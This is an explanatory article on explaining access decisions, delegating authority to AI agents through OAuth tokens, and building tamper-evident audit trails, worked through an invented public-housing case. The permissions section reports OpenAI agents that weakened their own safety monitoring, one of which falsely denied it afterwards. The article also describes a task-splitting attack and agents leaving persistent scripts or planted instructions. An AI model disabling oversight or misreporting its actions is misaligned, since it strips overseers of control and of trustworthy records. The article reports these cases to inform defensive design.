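The method handles refusals poorly because a refused request has no proof. In PolicyMaker, each statement could only add permissions, so a refusal meant that no chain of statements supported the request, and the system had nothing specific to show the person who asked. Blaze and colleagues did, however, allow for a system that, instead of simply refusing, could return extra restrictions that would make the request acceptable.

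### Sufficient reasons and recourse

Explaining a refusal well requires two ideas that are easily confused. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a decision, whatever the other facts are. Recourse is a change the affected person can make that would alter the decision.

In a criteria-based system, each failed criterion is a sufficient reason for refusal. For example, if a rule requires an up-to-date server and a known account, and a request has neither, fixing only one of these problems will still leave the request refused.

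By contrast, the scored refusal at 0.69 has only one sufficient reason, which is all four input values together, because raising any one of them to 1 would take the total above the threshold. Changing any one input can therefore reverse the refusal. A refusal on several separate criteria is easier to explain than a near miss on a score, but harder to reverse.

Both cases follow from the rule that a set of changeable facts offers recourse exactly when it includes at least one fact from every sufficient reason for the refusal. If the set includes no fact from one of these reasons, all the facts in that reason still hold after any change to the set, and by definition they force a refusal. Conversely, if no change to the facts in the set reverses the refusal, the remaining facts force it by themselves, so they contain a sufficient reason that shares no fact with the set.

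Sometimes the reasons for a refusal overlap. A hospital might bar untrained interns from patient files and bar all untrained staff from them after hours. An untrained intern who asks for a file at midnight is then refused for two reasons, each sufficient by itself. Both include the missing training, so completing the training is enough to get access. If the reasons have no fact in common, changing one fact is never enough, even if the explanation that suggested the change is true.

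The rule guarantees only that some change to the cited facts would work. A family over the savings limit could reduce its savings by a dollar, which changes the right fact, and still be over the limit. The request must also stay the same, since telling a student to apply for a different grant doesn't help them get this one.

### A true reason and a second refusal

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested whether language models' explanations respect this rule. In one constructed case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets over $100,000 and owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars admission.

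Given the rules and the application, the model Gemma-4-12B produced an accurate explanation that the family's assets exceeded the limit, and it cited the right regulation. But if the family spends down its assets and applies again, it will get a second refusal, this time because of the home. Each reason is enough for a refusal, and the two have no facts in common, so the explanation needed to include both.

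The study used seven sets of rules. Four came from software that controls access to documents, code and computing resources, and three from US programmes for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven sets, no single reason offered recourse in 95% to 100% of the refusals that had two or more sufficient reasons. The exception was the set of rules for a code-sharing site, where the reasons had a fact in common.

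Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals. By default, each model was given the rules, the request and the decision, and had to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program worked out exactly whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand as a check, and agreed with the program's result for 95% of them.

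The usual ways of checking an explanation missed the problem. When a refusal had several reasons, knowing whether the explanation cited a rule that had really applied did not help predict whether it offered recourse. That check scored 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, a person who changed everything the explanation mentioned would still have been refused.

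Asking a language model to judge whether the reasons were correct worked little better, with scores of 0.56 to 0.62. When Arunkumar V instead asked the judges whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and a weaker judge scored 0.67. An agency could therefore use a strong model to screen its refusal letters, but it would have to ask whether acting on the explanation would work, and test the model first.

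The strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI largely avoided the mistake, offering recourse in 92% to 99% of refusals that had several reasons, while the smallest models did so in 23% to 70%. The strongest group's average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more separate reasons. These models ran at low reasoning effort. At high effort on refusals with four or more reasons, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 93%, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78%.

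Arunkumar V tried other instructions because it might seem unfair to expect recourse from a short note for an audit log. The results are a useful guide to what an agency should do.

| Remedy | Effect on recourse |
|---|---|
| Ask what the person should change | Almost none, in three small models |
| Write to the person, at any length | Better in nine of 11 small models, mostly because the explanations were longer |
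| Let the model reason first | Four open models rose from 40–77% to 89–99% |
| Ask for every rule that caused the refusal | Gains of 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models with most room to improve |
| Compute the reasons and give them all to the model | 95% on average, in three small models |

Computing the reasons first makes the most sense where the agency owns the rules. The program that made the decision can list every sufficient reason exactly, so the language model only has to put them into readable sentences. Without the rules, the model has to guess the reasons. Gemma-4-31B offered recourse in all the public housing cases when it could read the rules and in 15% of them when it could not. An agency that adds a chatbot to a decision system it can't inspect should expect a rate of around 15%.

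The test behind all these percentages is lenient, because an explanation passes if at least one change to the facts it cites would work, even one it never suggests. When three small models had to tell people exactly what to change, more than 80% of their explanations proposed a definite change, but carrying it out succeeded in only 17% to 21%. The cases are also artificial combinations of facts, so they don't show how many real families face two bars at once.

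In 86% of the public housing refusals with several reasons, at least one reason rested entirely on something the applicant could not change, such as immigration status. The explanation should then make clear that nothing the family does will help. The study did not measure whether the models' explanations included this.

### Policies built to explain refusals

A complete list of reasons can be too long to be useful, since there may be hundreds of changes that would turn a refusal into a grant, most of them absurd. It also helps an attacker who is probing the rules. In *EXTree*, Chowdary and Sural (2026) try to address this when they organise the policy, before anyone makes a request.

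EXTree stores a policy as a tree. Each branching point tests one attribute, such as a person's role or department, and each complete path ends in a permission. A request that fails stops partway along a path. The software then searches outwards from that point for a nearby permission and adds up the penalties for the changes needed to reach it. Someone has to set these penalties beforehand. In the paper's example, the penalty is 20 for finishing a training course and 80 for changing role.

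The order in which a decision tree tests attributes strongly affects whether it can suggest a workable change when it refuses a request. Programmers often put first whichever attribute divides the cases most evenly, which tends to make decisions fast. Chowdary and Sural put the attributes that are hardest to change at the top and the easiest at the bottom, so that someone refused near the bottom is likely to need only easy changes. On one artificial policy of 1,000 rules, their order produced a workable suggestion within the search limits for 95% of refused requests, while the usual order produced none. Both trees granted the same permissions and took about the same time to decide requests.

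On a second, larger artificial policy, both orders usually found a set of changes, but people would have to change about seven attributes under the usual order and about four under the new one, which is still a lot. Results were more encouraging on a small policy modelled on a hospital, where one or two changes were normally enough under either order.

Organisations can also mark attributes as confidential, and the search then avoids suggestions that would reveal them. In a test with half the conditions hidden, the software could still explain about half of the refusals. With 70% hidden, it could explain none.

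The smallest change that would reverse a refusal is not always sensible advice. In one teaching example, the system refuses a manager in human resources with medium security clearance, and one search method recommends lowering the clearance. This would work, because the policy admits such managers only if their clearance is low. It also suggests that the policy is badly written, which probably matters more to the administrator than to the manager.

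### Explaining grants

The tenant experienced the pause as a refusal of rent, but for the policy engine it was a grant. Research on explaining access decisions has mostly focused on denials. Chowdary and Sural's comparison of six systems records which ones can explain a denial, but has no column for explaining a grant. This is understandable, since people rarely ask why a system let them in. Explaining grants matters more with agents, because if an agent does damage through a system that checks every request, the engine granted the request that caused it.

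A grant can take longer to explain than a refusal. Under a common kind of policy, the engine allows a request if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. One matching prohibition is enough to explain a refusal, but to explain a grant, the agency has to cite the permission and the facts that kept every prohibition from applying. With ten prohibitions, the explanation may need ten such facts, and a log that records only the matching rule will contain none of them.

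After an unwanted grant, the agency will also want to know what else its policy allows. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) asked language models to explain real access policies for cloud services and then predict whether each policy would allow particular requests. The explanations were fluent and consistent, but the reasoning models got only 59% to 68% of the predictions right, with Grok 3 scoring highest, on a test where half the requests should have been allowed. Newer models may well do better, but a readable summary of a policy is weak evidence that whoever wrote it understood the policy.

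Vatsa and colleagues built a tool that derives the full set of permitted requests mathematically and uses a language model only to shorten the description. If the shortened version differs too much from the exact one, the tool shows the exact one instead. In a trial, the tool raised the accuracy of people reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task. A similar tool could have let the housing agency compare the agent's permissions with the board's minutes before the first nightly run and find that an agent approved for flagging could also stop people's rent.

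## How authority passes from people to agents

The overnight agent pauses payments under a standing permission from the payments manager. An agent that works for one member of staff gets its authority less directly, and that authority may pass through several people or agents before any money moves. A delegation chain is the sequence of transfers of authority from a principal to the agent that acts.

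Suppose that on Friday, after the tenant's call, a caseworker types into the agency's daytime assistant: "Find out whether this tenant has moved. If not, release the rent." The assistant is the main agent. It plans the work and starts a sub-agent, a second agent with a narrower job, to deal with the payment system. The caseworker's account can read, pause and release payments for 300 tenants.

| Step | What moves | What to narrow | What can get lost |
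|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker to main agent | The instruction, and permission to act for the caseworker | From 300 tenants to this one | The reason for the request |
| Main agent to sub-agent | A smaller task, "release payment 4471", and permission for it | From reading and releasing to one release, within a few minutes | The condition "if not", and the caseworker's name |
| Sub-agent to payment system | A request, with proof of permission | To a single use | The main agent's part in it |

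Losing the condition is probably the most dangerous of these. The sub-agent receives an order to release a payment, with no indication that anyone was supposed to check an address first. If the main agent skipped the check, the later records would still show a properly authorised release.

### What a token contains

Software often carries authority in an access token, a short signed file that states what its holder may do. OAuth is a standard for issuing and delivering such tokens. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, notes that OAuth is already the main way to authorise agents under the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools. An authorization server issues the token. The payment system accepts it if the signature is genuine, the time limit hasn't passed and the token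 covers the request.

The main agent could simply forward the caseworker's token, but the sub-agent would then hold all the caseworker's permissions. Token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (the internet standard RFC 8693), lets the main agent trade that token for a more limited one. It presents the caseworker's token together with its own and asks for less, and the server issues a new token that names them both. After a second exchange, for the sub-agent, the important contents might be:

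```
sub:    caseworker 17
act:    payments sub-agent
          act:  main agent
scope:  release payment 4471
exp:    10:25
```

The "sub" (subject) entry identifies the person whose authority is being used. The "act" (actor) entry identifies the party now acting for that person, and an "act" entry nested inside another identifies the previous actor.

The nested entry provides only a weak audit trail. The standard treats earlier actors as information only, so the payment system isn't meant to base decisions on them. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain from one exchange to the next. A server could drop the inner entry, which identifies the main agent, and the token would still work. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026)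 finds that different kinds of token represent these relationships inconsistently, and that existing specifications have no agreed way to classify an actor, for example as a person or a piece of software.

Both are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the problem came up repeatedly at the IETF's recent San Francisco meeting, and asks what identifying agents means for the people behind them. An auditor needs the whole chain, but there is no obvious reason to tell the landlord register which caseworker is asking about this tenant. Prasad and colleagues therefore propose six formats. Some show a service the full chain, while others show only part of it or only the current actor.

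### Borrowed identities

Token exchange also permits impersonation, where the new token names the caseworker but not the agent. People can get the same effect without an exchange by giving an agent their password or running it under their own account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes sharing personal and work credentials with agents as a pattern that has quickly become common.

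The payment log would then read "caseworker 17 released payment 4471 at 10:14", even though the agent released it. Nobody could tell from the log, and if the release was a mistake, the caseworker would get the blame. A caseworker who released a friend's rent by hand could also claim that the agent had done it. Security engineers use the term non-repudiation for the assurance that people can't credibly deny their own acts, and NIST warns that agents running under a user's authority undermine it.

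NIST's approach is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to bind these to the person or system operating it. Without the binding, the caseworker would not be wrongly blamed for the agent's actions, but the log would not show which person or system the agent was acting for.

Giving an agent its own identity also leaves open how much it may do. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) wants authority never to grow as it passes along the chain, and wants the caseworker's permission to be necessary but not sufficient for each later step. Tallam rejects letting every agent inherit all of the caseworker's permissions, because each would then have far more power than its job needs. Tallam also rejects limiting every agent to its own fixed permissions, because it might then be unable to finish the job.

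One way to ensure this is to let the sub-agent do only what appears on all three of these lists: what the main agent could do, what it passed on, and what the agency allows this kind of sub-agent to do. The overlap can't be larger than any one list, so authority can only stay the same or shrink.

Even a well-limited token doesn't prove who is using it. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who obtains them, and NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. If an agency copies whole bearer tokens into its audit logs, anyone who can read the logs can use those tokens until they expire. Newer methods reduce this risk by tying a token to a secret that only the rightful agent holds.

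This is harder when the agent belongs to someone else. If the tenant's own AI assistant contacts the agency about the rent, the agency has to distinguish it from the tenant and from a fraudster's bot. According to the industry comments in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, existing bot detection is mainly designed to block automation, not to recognise a bot that someone has legitimately sent.

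### When every step passes its check

A policy engine could check each request in the chain correctly, and the requests could still add up to something that nobody authorised. Tallam calls the general problem authorization propagation and stresses that it can arise without an attacker.

An agent may still be able to use authority after it has been withdrawn. At 10:05 a manager moves the caseworker to another team and withdraws access to these tenants, but the sub-agent's token works until 10:25. Tallam compares three times at which a system might check whether the authority is still valid. A check only at the start misses the withdrawal. Checking at every access catches it but may stop the work halfway. A check just before delivering the result can keep a report from the wrong reader, but it comes too late for a payment.

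Short-lived tokens help less with agents than with people because agents act faster. An agent that acts once a second can take 600 actions in the ten minutes before a withdrawn token expires. Parakhin, whose work Tallam summarises, proposes limiting tokens by number of uses instead of by time. If an agent needs a fresh check after every 20 actions, it can take at most 20 on withdrawn authority, however fast it works. In Parakhin's analysis, this cut unauthorised operations by a factor of 120.

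Permissions can also widen without anyone deciding to widen them. Tallam describes three faults in a commercial AI platform, all since fixed:

- When the software failed to tie a user's session to one workspace, it silently fell back to a general login, and later requests reached material outside that workspace.
- A related function reported success even when this link had failed. The audit record showed a delegation that "did not exist in practice".
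- The platform verified the credentials of add-on agents but not the software they ran on, so a modified agent could have presented valid credentials.

Three bugs in one system are too few to show how common such faults are. The second bug is still alarming for anyone who relies on audit trails, because the system itself wrote the false entry. The engineers fixed the first two by making the request fail whenever the link failed, which annoys users but keeps the record accurate.

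The hardest problem arises when an agent combines information from separate sources. For example, one sub-agent is allowed to look up a tenant's new address, and another is allowed to read the list of buildings that the agency rents as refuges from domestic violence. The main agent combines the results and tells the caseworker that the tenant has moved to a refuge. Each lookup is permitted, but nobody has decided that this caseworker may know about the move to a refuge.

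In one study that Tallam cites, an attack split legitimate requests into subtasks that were each harmless but together broke security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. Tallam considers the problem unsolved in general, partly because nobody can specify in advance what a neural network will infer from its sources. Organisations can forbid particular combinations and track which results depend on which data. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor, which does this tracking, raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%.

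Correctly refusing an agent access to a file can also mislead the person it is working for. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of a company's liabilities, but the retrieval agent has no access to a restricted memo about one of them. The analyst may be entitled to a partial summary, but it shouldn't look complete. In the housing case, the main agent might report "no evidence that the register is wrong" because it couldn't open the complaints file in which the tenant had said the register was wrong. The access log would show that the agent was correctly refused access, but the caseworker would never have been told.

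### A trace of the whole workflow

Tallam's remedy is a single record that follows authority from the first request to the final result. It has four parts.

| Part of the trace | In the housing case |
|---|---|
| Who started the work, and their authority at that moment | Caseworker 17, with access to 300 tenants' payments at 10:02 |
| Who delegated to whom, and what authority passed | To the main agent, this tenant only; to the sub-agent, one release |
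| Which agent used what, when and under what authority | The main agent read the register at 10:06; the sub-agent released payment 4471 at 10:14 |
| Which results an agent combined | The main agent compared the register with the claim |

An independent reviewer should be able to judge from this record alone whether each access was authorised at the time, whether the delegation was valid, whether policy allowed the combination, and whether the caseworker was entitled to the result. The reviewer shouldn't have to rerun the work or look up anyone's current permissions, which may have changed since. The record must therefore include the withdrawal at 10:05, because without it the release at 10:14 looks proper.

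The trace also helps with repairs. If the agency later learns that one access was unauthorised, it can find every result that depended on that access, though this gets harder as chains lengthen.

Tallam sets out requirements but no working design, and finds no existing framework that meets them all. A complete trace may put the tenant's address and the refuge list in one file, so the agency would have to restrict access to the trace at least as carefully as it restricts access to the original data.

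### What NIST asked

In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public how to handle "on behalf of" delegation, how to link an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to approve something, and how to trace an agent's actions back to human authorisation so that nobody can plausibly deny them. They also asked how to keep an agent's permissions to a minimum when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. These are basic questions, and many organisations had already deployed agents. The proposed project covers agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

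Comments closed on April 2. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's authors. NIST's August post drew on the comments and announced a second post on the principles behind durable agent design. That post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on October 27. NIST ultimately plans to publish a practice guide with example systems that it builds from commercial technology.

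### Permission and instruction

A valid token shows that the agent had permission to act, but the principal may still not have wanted the act. The caseworker wanted the rent released only if the tenant hadn't moved, and the token doesn't record that condition.

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two recent incidents in which its own agents weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent relied on an earlier instruction about something else, and the other falsely denied afterward what it had done. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

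No access check stopped these agents in time, whatever permissions they held. A permissions log might accurately record an identified agent making a change within its rights, on a task set by a real user. To see what went wrong, a reviewer would have to compare the change with the wording of the instruction. An audit trail therefore needs the original instruction and each version that one agent passed to the next. Tallam's four parts don't include these, though Tallam lists the difference between what an agent can do and what a requester has conditionally authorised as a subject for future work.

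Automated checks can fail because of the same ambiguity. In an evaluation that Tallam cites, the permission system of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, missed 81% of the actions it should have caught. The test scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

Some researchers want to base an agent's permissions on the instruction it was given. Sharma and colleagues, also covered in Tallam's survey, list the tool calls that a written task should require and raise a warning when an agent departs from the list. FAI's *Human Anchored Intent Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, a response to the NIST concept paper, would tie authority to a stated intent. Each transfer of authority would carry a signature, grant narrower authority than the one before it, and be traceable to a human, whom the record would identify by a pseudonym.

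Both schemes do very well in tests against prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads. These results are only indirect evidence of how the schemes would handle cases like the OpenAI incidents, in which the agents misread instructions from their own side. A person or a program still has to turn "release the rent if the tenant hasn't moved" into a list of permitted actions, and may get it wrong.

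But a person can check that list before the agent acts. NIST warns against asking people to approve every step, because they soon click "allow" without reading, and their approvals are then weak evidence of what they wanted. It mentions approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions as one way to ask less often. The caseworker's plan would have two lines, "compare the address with the register" and "release payment 4471 if they match", and a reader would easily notice a missing "if".

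## What an audit trail records and how it is protected

A caseworker can spot a missing condition in an agent's plan before the agent acts. Anyone investigating afterwards has to rely on what the agency's systems recorded at the time, and on nobody having changed those records since.

### The record of one pause

The table below shows an invented record of the grant at 2:14 on Tuesday morning. Some of its fields contain hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from a file or record. The same data always give the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

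| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 8842 |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 02:14:07 UTC, before the action |
| Written by | The gateway in front of the payment system |
| Agent and model | Address checker 3.2, using matching model 1.8 |
| Principal | The payments team |
| Delegation chain | Payments manager, then the address checker's account |
| Request | Pause payment 4471 |
| Inputs | The tenant's claim and the register entry as they stood at 02:14, each with a hash; score inputs 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 |
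| Policy version | Pause rules 12, with their weights and the 0.70 threshold, issued under the board's approval of 3 March |
| Decision | Granted, with a score of 0.73 |
| Human approval | None before the pause. Record 8911 adds that caseworker 9 let it stand at 08:40 |
| Outcome | Record 8843 adds that the payment system confirmed the pause at 02:14:08 |
| Link | The hash of record 8841 |

The gateway writes record 8842 before it lets the request through, so the record can't include the result. Nobody should add the result later, because a log that staff can edit is poor evidence. The result and the caseworker's click each get a separate record that refers back to 8842.

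Like the score inputs, the register entry has to be stored as a copy. If record 8842 only pointed to the register, and the landlord corrected the flat number on Wednesday, a reader on Friday would conclude that the agent had misread the number. The hash lets an auditor check that the copy is the right one.

### Two drafts of a common format

There is no agreed standard for what such a record must contain, but two proposals from 2026 address related questions. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a logging format, including the field names. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes how users, agents and outside services could each keep records that fit together, and includes sample records only as illustrations.

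Both are Internet-Drafts, so neither is a standard yet. Their authors can change or abandon them, and each version expires after six months. The version by Kuehlewind and Birkholz expired on 19 November 2026, and Sharif's expires in February 2027.

| Field in the housing record | Logging format | Architecture's sample action record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | Required | Absent |
| Model version | Optional | Absent |
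| Principal | No field | Present |
| Delegation chain | A separate record for each hand-over to another agent | Present |
| Inputs | Optional, as a hash only | Absent |
| Policy version | Optional | Absent, but the permission's scope and expiry are present |
| Human approval | Optional field for overrides; separate record when the agent refers a decision to someone | Separate record |
| Outcome | Required | Absent |
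| Link to an earlier record | Required, with a hash | Present, by number only |

An agency that filled in only the fields Sharif requires could not tell the tenant who the agent had acted for or which rule had allowed the request. The format requires a "trust level" from L0 to L4, but this measures how thoroughly other systems have verified the agent's identity, so an agent at L4 can still be wrong about the addresses it checks.

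Kuehlewind and Birkholz add a separate type of record, which the housing record lacks, for each change in authority, such as when the manager withdrew the caseworker's access on Friday. An auditor reading these records in order could work out what authority was in force at any moment.

Sharif's most useful idea is a field that states whether the record was written before, during or after the action. A log written afterwards may be accurate, but it can't show that any check took place before the action. For high-risk systems, the draft therefore calls for a record of the authorisation before any payment, hand-over to another agent or other action that changes something outside the agent, followed by a record of the result.

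But the field does not prove when the record was written. In the draft's worked example, an agent transfers £500 after checking the recipient against a sanctions list. The record marked as written before that check includes how long the check took, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the check finished. This is surely a mistake in the example, but the record would pass most of the tests that the draft sets for validators. A timestamp from an outside authority, which the draft makes optional, would be better evidence. If that timestamp is earlier than the payment system's record of the payment, the authorisation came first.

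### Where the record is made

Suppose that on Tuesday night the agent also schedules a small script on the server to pause payment 4471 again every Thursday. The agent's run ends at 3:00. On Friday the caseworker releases the rent. The following Thursday the script runs, and the tenant's rent stops again, though no agent is running.

| Where the agency makes records | What they include | What they miss |
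|---|---|---|
| Agent framework, the software that runs the agent | The prompt, the model's reply and the tool call that created the script | The script running on Thursday |
| Gateway between the agent and other systems | The script's request, if it has to pass through the gateway | Which instruction led to the script |
| Operating system of the agent's server | The script file, the scheduler and the network connection | What the agent was trying to do |
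| Payment system | The second pause and the account behind it | Everything before the request arrived |

Some tools combine framework and operating-system records. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier tool that links a model's replies to events on the server if they happen close together, look similar and come from a process that the agent started. These criteria don't help link the script to the agent, because the server's scheduler starts it days later.

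Their own tool, AgentLoupe, attaches labels inside the operating system. When the agent sends a prompt to the model, the tool gives the exchange a number. Processes the agent starts and files it writes get the same number, as does any program that later opens or runs one of those files. The script's network connection on Thursday would therefore still have the number of Tuesday's exchange.

Bao and colleagues tested this on two attacks. In one, an agent installed an hourly job that opened a remote-control connection, and the tool traced the connection back to the original request. In the other, an agent left a malicious instruction in a file, an agent in a later session read and followed it, and the tool linked the two sessions. The tool slowed three ordinary programming tasks by between 4.5% and 8%. Two demonstrations don't establish how reliable the method is, and they have not measured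 how often the labels spread too far or fail to spread. If too many files carry a label, an investigator could wrongly blame one prompt for much of the server's activity.

It may be easier to stop the agent from leaving scripts behind. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, advises identifying and restricting the ways an agent's activity could persist, and routing any network access the agent needs through a monitored gateway. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) includes a similar layer in its design for whole applications. This layer sits between agents, tools and data, applies the rules and produces the audit events, so the records don't depend on any agent's cooperation.

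### Records by the agent and records by others

An agent's own log is the easiest record to produce and contains details that no other system has, but it is the weakest evidence of what the agent did. The fault that makes an agent pause the wrong payment can also make it log the wrong payment. An agent that crashes may log nothing. An agent can also deliberately leave things out, which is a reasonable worry after the OpenAI incident in which an agent weakened its monitoring and then denied it.

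The payment system's record avoids these problems because it describes the request as it arrived. If the agent logged a pause of payment 4471 but the payment system logged a pause of 4417, the tenant whose payment was 4417 has lost their rent. Kuehlewind and Birkholz write that an agent recording itself can produce useful data but "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party". Sharif allows self-recording only at the two lowest trust levels and recommends an independent recorder, with its own signing key, for the higher levels.

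Sharif goes too far in writing that such a recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records". The housing agency runs the gateway and the payment system as well as the agent, so the gateway is independent of the agent but not of the agency. If the tenant sues the agency, the agency has an obvious incentive to omit or alter records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened, or of all the operators colluding.

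The payment system's record also can't replace the agent's, because it contains nothing about addresses and so doesn't show why the agent asked for the pause. An auditor needs both records and a way to match them.

The Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes matching harder than it should be. A July 2026 release let companies control centrally which agents may use which systems, through the same services that manage staff logins. But the protocol still has no built-in standards for tracing and logging, according to Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*. A company can therefore control whether the agent may use the landlord register without getting a usable record of what it did there. If the register and the payment system log requests differently and share no reference number, someone has to match the entries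 by time and guesswork. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose passing a common identifier with every request, which would solve this if the tool suppliers agreed to record it.

### Hash chains and signatures

Suppose that after the tenant complains, somebody at the agency wants to add to record 8911 that the caseworker phoned the tenant before letting the pause stand. In an ordinary database, they can do this with one edit, and there will be no record of the change.

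In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before it. Editing record 8911 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in record 8912. To hide the edit, a forger has to put the new hash into 8912, which changes the hash of 8912, and then update every later record in the same way.

Sharif estimates that preparing and hashing a record takes about a tenth of a millisecond, so a forger could recompute a million later records in under two minutes. A hash chain alone protects against careless editing and damaged files, but not against someone who controls the whole log.

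Digital signatures make forgery harder. The recorder signs each record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Producing a valid signature for an altered record requires the secret key, but someone at the agency who has it can still alter records and re-sign them. At Sharif's estimate of two milliseconds a record, re-signing a million records takes about 35 minutes.

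The remedy is for the agency to send the latest hash each morning to a witness it doesn't control, such as an auditor or an ombudsman. That hash depends on every record in the chain, so if the agency later rewrites record 8911, the recomputed chain ends in a different hash from the one the witness holds.

### Merkle trees

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) points out that to check one old record in a hash chain against the latest hash, an auditor has to work through everything in between. For a log of 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event was there could take 800 MB of data with a chain, compared with 3 KB using the paper's design.

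It is based on the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. With four records, it looks like this:

```
            root
          /      \
        AB        CD
       /  \      /  \
      A    B    C    D
```

A, B, C and D are the hashes of the four records. AB is the hash of A and B together, CD is the hash of C and D together, and the root is the hash of AB and CD together. The witness keeps only the root.

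To prove that the third record is in the log, the agency gives the auditor the record and two hashes, D and AB. The auditor then:

1. hashes the record to get C;
2. hashes C with D to get CD;
3. hashes AB with CD and compares the result with the root that the witness holds.

If the two roots match, the record is in the log in exactly that form, because nobody knows how to construct a different record that leads to the same root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three records, which may concern other tenants.

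Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Eight records need three hashes, and a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records needs 20. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is 640 bytes. For a chain of the same length, the auditor could need up to a million hashes, or about 34 MB.

A second kind of proof shows that the agency has only added to the log. Suppose the log had four records on Tuesday and eight on Friday. The left half of Friday's tree is Tuesday's tree, so hashing Tuesday's root together with the hash of the right half should give Friday's root. The agency supplies the hash of the right half, and the auditor does the calculation. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

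Without this second proof, the agency could keep two logs and show one to the tenant's tribunal and the other to its auditor. Each log would be internally consistent. An operator may well have reasons to do something like this. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the examples of leaving an entry out, or publishing it one day and removing it the next. Crosby and Wallach's method catches a double log only if the auditors exchange the roots they have received, or if the agency publishes its roots where everyone sees the same ones. The method also assumes that at least one auditor is honest, and it offers no protection unless someone requests proofs.

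Sharif's format starts a new chain for each run of the agent, so deleting a whole night's records would break no link. Deleting only the last few records of a night would also break no link, although the record that closes the run would be missing. The draft recommends keeping a summary hash of each run in a separate system that only allows additions, and an agency that doesn't do this loses most of the protection.

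### True when written, and complete

This mathematics protects a record only after someone has added it to the log. If the register's flat number was wrong at 2:14, the log will preserve the wrong number. Crosby and Wallach write that a malicious source can "insert garbage", and their method will then prove only that the entry hasn't changed since it was added.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz would add remote attestation, which is evidence about the machine and software that produced a record. It could show that the agency's gateway was running the approved program and not a modified copy. This would rule out some false records, but the approved program could still record a false input.

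The proofs also can't show that the log is complete. A record that never entered the log has no hash, so checking the hashes can't reveal that it's missing. The only remedy is to compare the log with a record that another system keeps independently. If the payment system shows 31 pauses on Tuesday night and the audit trail has 30, one is missing from the trail. But an agent's decision *not* to flag a payment changes nothing in any other system, so if the agent doesn't log it, probably nobody will ever know about it.

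### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires much less than the full record of a pause. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications. They must also help the provider (usually the developer) and the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor how it works. The article lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

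Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or delegation chains. An agency could comply with a plain log that its own staff can edit, although a court might give that log little weight.

Article 19, also at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A tenant who complains in the seventh month might find that the agency has already deleted the record. The agency would then have to argue that six months suited a system that can stop people's rent, which would be difficult if tenants had a year to appeal.

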